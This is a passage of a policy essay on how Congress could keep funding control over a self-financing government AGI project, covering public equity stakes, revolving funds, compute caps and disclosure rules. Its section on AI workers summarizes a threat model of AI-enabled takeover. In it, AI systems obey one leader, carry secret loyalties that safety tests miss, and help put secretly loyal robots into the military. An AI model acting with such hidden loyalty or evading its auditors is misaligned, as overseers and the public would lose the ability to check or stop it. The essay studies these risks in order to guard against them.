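The government could also own part of the companies that already earn money from AI. Schena counts 30 deals, worth $27 billion in total, through which the Trump administration has invested in private companies since January 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the administration obtained 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip production, into shares at $20.47 each. Money that Congress had approved as subsidies thus became an investment. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that the value of Intel's shares later rose fourfold.

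NOTUS also reported preliminary talks about AI companies voluntarily giving the government shares, possibly to fund payments to American households. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first raised the idea with President Trump in early 2025. Anthropic was not in talks about giving up equity, according to a person familiar with the matter. On June 5, 2026, Trump nevertheless said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). People in the industry had in mind small stakes of between 1 and 5 percent (Axios, *Trump*, 2026).

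In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) cites a recent valuation of $852 billion, which would make the stake worth $42.6 billion. OpenAI would donate the shares, according to The Next Web (2026). The news came days after the government delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, which suggests why a company might want the government to share its financial interests.

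Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI receipts to pay a tax in new shares until the government held half of each company. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. Five percent of that each year would be $350 billion, enough to pay every American just over $1,000.

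| Arrangement | Share of each company | Where the proceeds would go | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal stakes | Varies; 9.9% of Intel | The government, with no set use | 30 deals by July 2026 |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Undecided; perhaps a public fund or "Trump accounts," a savings program for children | Very preliminary talks in July 2026 |
| Sanders bill | 50% | A trust fund in the Treasury | Introduced in June 2026 |

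None of these arrangements is designed to pay for a government AGI project. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would produce little income soon, because companies that lose money seldom pay dividends. If the government sold the shares for $42.6 billion, the proceeds would almost cover a year of OpenAI's current losses, but the project could not simply keep the money.

The Sanders bill would let the fund pay out about 5 percent of its value each year, but only through congressional appropriations. It reserves that money for payments to the public and for needs such as health care, education and housing. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly.

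But the bill's controls on payouts would not cover money the companies kept. Suppose an AI company earns $50 billion and its directors, some of them chosen by the government, decide to spend $5 billion on research the president wants. The company pays no dividend, so the Treasury receives nothing and Congress has nothing to appropriate. GAO's uranium decision would probably not apply, because the company would be selling its own product, not government property. The Sanders bill's commission would make it harder for the president to direct such spending. If a department held the stake under the president's orders instead, there would be no such protection unless Congress added it.

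Public payments could also make a refusal harder. If every household received $1,000 a year from AI profits, members of Congress who voted to restrict the companies would risk their constituents' checks. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government with shares might hesitate to enforce safety rules that reduced their value. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) raises the same concern about decisions to limit a model's release.

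The proposals have public support but no clear path into law. In a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans favored a compulsory transfer of half the companies' stock. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for the stakes Trump was discussing. According to the Congressional Research Service study, companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer in court. Altman told Sanders that he wanted the public to own shares but could not support a 50 percent stake, according to Fortune (2026).

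Roll Call (2026) judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The incoming Democratic majorities would still have to override a veto if Trump opposed it. Schena wrote in July that the administration had made little progress on the sovereign wealth fund Trump first suggested in February 2025. In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

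### AI workers and the payroll

Congress can also refuse to pay the people who work on a project, as Boland thought his amendment did. Even if the AGI project earned enough to pay for its computers, a ban on paying its staff with appropriated money could stop government employees from working on it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove a related limit on leaders. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and other workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could replace these people and obeyed only the leader, the leader would no longer need their cooperation. The three researchers estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if AI by then used computing as efficiently as the human brain does.

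Their larger concern is that a small group could use AI to take over a country. AI that replaces people might openly obey one leader, or its developers might give it a secret loyalty that safety tests fail to detect. A few people might also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. In one of their fictional scenarios, the United States starts a central AI project in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and those systems help him put secretly loyal robots into the military.

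Replacing the project's staff with AI would weaken Congress's position in a funding dispute, much as it would in a coup, though a funding dispute is much less extreme. If the project employed 2,000 people at an average of $300,000 a year, its payroll would be $600 million. If AI replaced 1,900 of them, the payroll would fall to $30 million, less than Saudi Arabia gave the Contras. A private company or foreign partner could easily pay the remaining 100 people, and Congress could not stop the AI workers by withholding salaries, because they would have none.

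However, automation would not make the project much cheaper. In the earlier example, the project cost $100 billion a year and the original payroll was only 0.6 percent of that, while the AI workers would need more chips and electricity. Salaries give Congress leverage because the project needs people to do the work, even though payroll is a small share of the cost. The main effect of automation would be to remove employees who could resign, refuse an order or tell Congress what was happening.

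The Contra operation gives mixed evidence on how much those employees matter. The CIA's field officers at first obeyed the ban, but most of the people North recruited cooperated and kept quiet. The supply flights were exposed only when Hasenfus was captured, and if his plane had been a drone, there would have been wreckage but nobody to capture.

The argument about AI workers, which Forethought published in April 2025, depends on AI systems much more capable than those available then and on robots for physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate at the time and might eventually cost less than $1. Until robots can do most of the work in a data center, an AGI project will need technicians and electricians who can walk out.

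The most important uncertainty is whom the AI workers would obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect pressure to make government AI follow both the law and its leaders, but they worry that a president could demand priority for his own orders. AI workers that reliably refused to carry out unlawful spending would protect Congress better than North's colleagues did. If they put the president's orders above the law, Congress would lose the protection it gets from people's reluctance to carry out such spending.

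### Customers, suppliers and publicity

An AGI project that no longer needed money from Congress would still depend on customers and suppliers. Customers could cancel their contracts, and a chipmaker or power company could refuse to supply the project. These constraints would matter most while the project was still growing and needed new chips every year.

But customers and suppliers have different interests from Congress. A bank that buys an AI service cares whether it works, not whether Congress has approved the seller's other activities. A supplier can refuse a private company more safely than it can refuse the government. Nvidia and AMD need export licenses, and the government is a major shareholder in Intel. A president could use these ties to keep the project supplied after Congress turned against it.

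Large revenue is also hard to hide. The Enterprise concealed $47 million in Swiss accounts, but a project earning $40 billion a year would have many customers, and its banks and competitors would notice. A secret AGI project that paid for itself through sales is therefore unlikely. A smaller secret program inside a known project would be easier to conceal. A $100 million program, for example, would equal 0.25 percent of $40 billion in revenue.

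An administration might not try to hide the income. Trump announced the Venezuelan oil sales himself, and Congress still had trouble finding out where the money went. Even with complete accounts, Congress would need a new law to stop a project that did not depend on appropriations. Overriding a veto of that law would take two-thirds of both chambers, while a majority in one chamber is normally enough to block an appropriation. Congress would avoid this problem by passing rules before the project had income.

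A self-funding government AGI project would create a new danger, even though private AI companies already operate without appropriations. The companies have great power, but they cannot classify their work, command soldiers or grant export licenses, and the government can regulate them. A government project could combine a company's income with the president's legal powers. Congress limits how presidents use those powers by controlling spending, so independence from appropriations would matter more in a government project than in a private company.

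The objection is stronger against the idea that a president would need a government project at all. Aschenbrenner expected an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture, and not necessarily outright nationalization. A president could go further and ask a private company to do the work at its own expense in return for faster approvals or lighter regulation. The company's customers and investors would pay for it, and no agency would have to keep any money. Congress would have no appropriation to refuse, though it could still prohibit the exchange or regulate the company directly.

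## Rules for money that a government AGI project earns

Congress could use the law that creates an AGI project to decide who keeps the project's income. A president who wanted the project would then have to accept the restrictions to get it. Two published designs for a centralized project offer useful ideas about oversight, but they focus on dangerous AI and barely cover money.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts with authority granted by an act of Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a model at a new level of computing power, and a supermajority of the board to move a model from one stage of development to the next. An inspector general with technical staff could examine how the project managed its risks, and GAO could audit its use of public funds.

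This design does not cover what the project might sell or who would keep the proceeds. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, executive branch officials and two internal teams, but not directly to Congress. The board would have as little authority as possible beyond technical safety. It could stop a dangerous training run, but probably not a safe one that the project paid for with license fees after Congress had refused to fund it.

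Forethought recommends that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations oversee any centralized project. It also recommends letting several organizations sell access to the project's AI, so that no single seller controls it. The recommendation does not specify whether the sellers would pay the project or the Treasury.

### Depositing all income in the Treasury

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act already provides the simplest rule. A project run by a federal agency would have to send its license fees to the Treasury, so it could not use them to keep operating if Congress refused to fund it.

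The Supreme Court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024) gives this rule some constitutional support. The Court held that the Appropriations Clause covers money "otherwise destined for the general fund of the Treasury," even if an agency draws it from somewhere else. By that reasoning, the clause would cover an AGI project's fees held in a private account and would have covered the $16 million surplus from the missile sales. But the parties had not disputed the point, so a later court might not extend it that far.

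The deposit rule failed to stop the Enterprise because North ignored it and the Treasury had no way of knowing it was owed money. Congress could make the rule harder to ignore by putting part of the burden on customers. Suppose a bank owes an AGI project $100 million. If the law said that only a payment to the Treasury would settle the debt, the bank would be reluctant to send the money to a shell company, because it might have to pay twice. Such a law would not have deterred Iran, but an AGI project's customers would mostly be companies with lawyers to warn them of that risk.

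The project could also accept payment in forms other than money. For example, a company might lend it computers in return for early access to a model. The law would therefore need to count anything of value as income. It could charge donated computing against the project's budget at the market price and have the Treasury hold any shares the project received.

### A fund with a ceiling

Having to send all its earnings to the Treasury could make it hard for the project to run a business. If demand for the AI doubled in March, the project might have to wait for the next appropriation to rent more computers. Congress could instead give it a revolving fund, an account that lets an agency keep and spend its receipts without a new appropriation each year. The 1991 law on military cover companies similarly lets them pay expenses from their earnings, and requires them to send the rest to the Treasury.

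The fund would need a ceiling on yearly spending as well as on its balance. Suppose a project costs $100 billion a year and earns $80 billion, and Congress refuses it any more money:

| Rule | Income it may spend per year | Reserve | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project keeps everything | $80 billion | $50 billion | 2.5 years |
| Ceiling on the balance only | $80 billion | $5 billion | 3 months |
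| Ceilings on balance and spending | $10 billion | $5 billion | About 20 days |
| All income goes to the Treasury | Nothing | Nothing | At once |

If the rules capped only the project's balance, the project could avoid the cap by spending money as fast as it arrived. If its income later rose to $100 billion, the project would never run out of money.

A ceiling set as a percentage of income would also be weak, because it would rise as the project grew. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, has a better type of ceiling. It may draw no more than 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, so its limit does not rise when the Federal Reserve earns more. The limit was about $734 million in fiscal 2022.

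But the Bureau can keep and invest what it does not spend. By September 2022 it had saved nearly $340 million, more than half of the $641.5 million it had requested that year. Its director must take the savings into account when requesting more, but the law does not cap them. An AGI project with the same freedom could save enough to keep running after it was refused more money.

A ceiling would not have stopped the Enterprise, because only its Swiss money manager had the full accounts. A ceiling is useful for a project that operates openly and whose leaders want to obey the law.

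### The agencies that fund themselves

The Bureau also shows that Congress need not vote on an agency's money every year. The Federal Reserve Board charges the regional Federal Reserve Banks whatever it needs to cover its expenses. In a concurring opinion in the 2024 case, Justice Elena Kagan noted that no federal bank regulator depends on ordinary appropriations. Nearly two-thirds of the federal budget in fiscal 2022 did not require periodic appropriations. Congress authorized all of this spending by law, unlike the Enterprise's spending.

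Associations of payday lenders challenged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, arguing that each chamber of Congress must be able to cut off an agency by declining to renew its money. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because a law making an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for spending it. The Constitution limits appropriations for armies to two years but sets no such limit for other purposes.

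Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, warned in dissent that this test would allow a law letting the executive branch draw "as much money as it wants" forever. He noted that the government's lawyer had conceded that, under the government's reading, private sources could pay for an entire agency.

Alito's warning fits an AGI project better than it fits the Bureau, whose funding is capped. A short law allowing the project to spend all its license fees on AI research would identify a source and a purpose, so it would probably satisfy the majority. Congress could then stop the money only by passing another law, which the president could veto. The two-year limit might apply if a court considered the project part of an army, but that argument would be hard to win for a research program in a civilian department.

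The ruling therefore allows Congress to give up its yearly control but does not require it to. The Regulatory Review's *Why the Court’s CFPB Decision Is Correct and Important* (2024) defends the decision but argues that time limits on agency funding are generally a good idea.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson explained that Congress made the Bureau independent to keep powerful financial companies from using the yearly appropriations process to weaken their regulator. That reasoning applies more naturally to the people who oversee AI than to a project that builds it. Congress could give Hastings-Woodhouse's board a permanent source of funds, so that it keeps working during a funding dispute, and still make the project ask for money every year. Exempting only the board would also be a much smaller exception to yearly control than exempting a project costing $100 billion, which would spend more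 than 130 times the Bureau's 2022 limit.

### Running the project as a government corporation

Congress might make the project a government corporation. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* defines one as an agency that Congress creates to provide a market-oriented service and roughly cover its costs with its revenue. In 2011 there were 17, including the Postal Service and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company. Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act in 1945, partly because the number of these corporations had grown so much during World War II.

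The Act, now part of the U.S. Code, bars an agency from establishing or acquiring a corporation to act for it unless a law specifically authorizes this. A wholly owned corporation must send the president a business-type budget each year, with estimates of its income, spending and surplus. The president may change the budget before sending it to Congress. *31 USC 9104* directs Congress to consider the budget and make the corporation's money available for expenses, but it does not prevent the corporation from financing itself if another law allows it to.

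The U.S. Code's *§ 9105. Audits* requires an inspector general or an independent auditor to check the corporation's accounts. If the corporation has no inspector general, its head chooses the auditor. Congress receives the results in an annual report, due within 180 days of the end of the corporation's fiscal year. Money spent on the first day of a fiscal year could therefore go unreported for almost 18 months. The U.S. Code also requires the Treasury, or a bank it approves, to keep the corporation's accounts, apart from a temporary account of up to $50,000, but the secretary of the treasury can waive this requirement.

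The Act mainly controls corporations that Congress knows about, so it did not stop the Enterprise. Its rules on budgets, bank accounts and the creation of corporations were in force in the 1980s, and GAO then audited the corporations it covered at least once every three years. No law had authorized North to set up companies to do the government's work, and accounts in Geneva would have violated the banking rule if the Enterprise had been a government corporation. But Hakim legally owned the companies, and nobody in the government acknowledged them.

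It would be more useful for a publicly acknowledged AGI corporation, if Congress paid attention. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress can restrict how corporations use their money but seldom does. The corporations' budgets are complicated, and members have little reason to study an agency that barely affects the federal budget. A profitable AGI corporation could easily benefit from the same neglect. GAO's *Congress Should Consider Revising Basic Corporate Control Laws* found that 23 corporations, about half of those that existed then, were outside the accountability provisions altogether.

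Congress could correct this by listing the AGI corporation in the Act, removing the Treasury's waiver, and barring the corporation from spending anything until Congress approved that year's budget. Congress would also have to include partly owned companies if the project grew out of the proposals for public stakes in AI developers.

### Yearly limits on computing power

A dollar limit would not count donated computing unless the law assigned it a dollar value, and AI workers have no salaries for Congress to withhold. Congress could therefore also limit how much computing the project uses each year. It already limits troops in a similar way, since the annual defense authorization act sets how many active-duty troops each service may have, separately from the money to pay them.

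AI researchers measure computing in floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project to report each time its computing grew by a set factor. She cites AI companies that set their own thresholds for safety tests at twofold, fourfold or sixfold increases. Those thresholds trigger a safety check, whereas a budget limit would apply to the total computing the project used over the year.

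Suppose Congress allows the project 10^27 computing operations for the year, and the project has used nine-tenths of them. A company then offers to donate computers that could perform another 5 × 10^26. The project could use only a fifth of that capacity before reaching its limit, whereas a dollar limit that ignored gifts would let it accept the whole offer.

The limit would loosen as algorithms improved. If researchers found a way to train the same model with half the computation, the project could do twice as much under the same limit. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to measure "effective compute," which adjusts for such improvements, but the people best placed to estimate the adjustment would work for the project. A limit on the raw number of operations, which Congress revised each year, would be cruder but harder to manipulate.

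An equivalent rule for the Contras would have limited how many tons of weapons American officials could help deliver, whoever paid for them. It would have covered the rifles bought with Saudi money, but enforcing it would still have required someone to count the weapons. Large data centers are easier to find than Swiss bank accounts because they use so much electricity. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a national laboratory study whether monitoring energy use could reveal unauthorized training.

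She also describes chips that would need a license to operate. According to a RAND Corporation study, such chips were possible but perhaps several years away. She would use them to verify international treaties, but they could also enforce a limit set by Congress. They would help only if the president could not issue the licenses alone, for example if the independent board also had to approve them.

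### Banning the work instead of the money

The rules on income and spending would matter less if Congress controlled the work directly. It could forbid federal officials and contractors to train models above a certain size for the government unless a current law allowed it. The source of the money would then be irrelevant, as it was under the 1986 ban on intelligence cooperation with South Africa. A similar ban on helping the Contras would have applied to North's work with the Enterprise if it had covered the National Security Council staff.

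Congress could keep the advantage that yearly appropriations give it by permanently banning training except under temporary permission, which might last one year. If either chamber refused to renew that permission, further training would be illegal, even if the project earned $100 billion and needed nothing from the Treasury. The Constitution's two-year limit on army funding has a similar purpose. Alexander Hamilton, whom the Supreme Court's majority quoted, wrote that the limit would force Congress to reconsider "once at least in every two years" whether to keep an army.

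Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, suggests requiring congressional authorization before the executive branch deploys highly capable AI. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, doubts that such laws would be easy to pass or enforce. A president could veto them, interpret them narrowly or classify the relevant facts. The veto would be less of an obstacle if the restriction were in the law that created the project, because vetoing the restriction would also mean vetoing the project.

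Narrow readings of the law are harder to prevent. If the law restricted "training," officials might argue that it did not cover improvements to a finished model, or a new model that a company trained on its own and then gave the government access to. Congress would have to define the banned work by its result and include models that others built at the government's request. A president might also object that the ban interfered with his military powers. That objection would be weaker against limits on a new domestic institution than against Boland II, which the White House said could not restrict conversations with foreign leaders.

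The ban would also need criminal penalties, which Boland II lacked. Congress could make contracts for unauthorized work unenforceable in court. A chip supplier would hesitate to deliver $5 billion of equipment if it could not sue for payment.

### Naming partners, donors and contractors

Under the 1991 rules, a finding must disclose whether an outsider is taking part in a covert action, but it need not name the outsider. An AGI project should have to tell Congress more. It could report the name of each partner, donor and major contractor, the value of any money or computing each provided, and what each received in return. Forethought similarly recommends telling legislators from all major parties who uses the most powerful AI systems, for what purpose and with how much computing.

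This rule might have changed the debate over the Contras more than any other. If House members had received a truthful report on the Saudi money in April 1985, they would have known that refusing aid would not stop the war and that they needed a stronger law.

McFarlane and North would have written the report themselves and could have left names out. Congress could therefore require contractors and banks to send it their own lists, which its staff could compare with the project's. Hiding a name would then require both the project and the contractor or bank to lie. Congress could not compel a foreign king to file a list, but it could require one from an American company that ran a data center he had paid for.

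Disclosure might discourage some partners, especially governments that do not want to be seen helping. Companies would worry about trade secrets. Confidential reports to a few committees would reduce both problems, but fewer people could then notice an omission.

### Funding fights and secrecy

Yearly control of the project's money creates safety risks. If Congress and the president deadlocked over funding, the people who test and guard the AI might have to stop work while the finished models still existed. Managers short of funds might also cut safety research first, because it earns nothing. A president could also pressure Congress by warning that a refusal would leave the models unprotected, and Congress might then feel obliged to fund everything.

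Congress could avoid much of this by paying for security and safety separately and further in advance. Kagan's opinion cites appropriations that lasted two years and five years. A five-year appropriation for guarding and testing existing models would let Congress refuse money for a new model without endangering anyone. Officials might label ordinary development as safety work to use the protected money, so an outside board would have to approve what counted as security or safety work.

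Secrecy would be harder to overcome. Rozenshtein uses legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" to describe AI that runs inside a classified program and that even its designers cannot fully explain. He proposes an independent inspector general for AI with technical experts and access to secrets, but warns that the agencies being inspected might win over the inspector. An auditor who confirmed that the project had spent $2 billion on electricity and chips still might not know whether the project had used them for medical research or a cyberattack.

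Auditors would therefore have to combine financial audits with records of how the project used its computers. The project could send GAO a record of each payment and each large computing job as it happened, in a form that managers could not later alter. GAO would need staff with security clearances and enough expertise to understand these records. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that GAO or existing inspectors general have the technical knowledge to judge the project's safety, but matching payments to computing jobs would be easier.

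AI could do some of that matching. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup, and Congress could require the project's AI bookkeepers to report hidden accounts in the same way. The Enterprise's books stayed private because everyone who kept them worked for its owners. An AI bookkeeper would be no better if the project's managers could secretly change its instructions, so the auditors would have to inspect the AI as well as the accounts.
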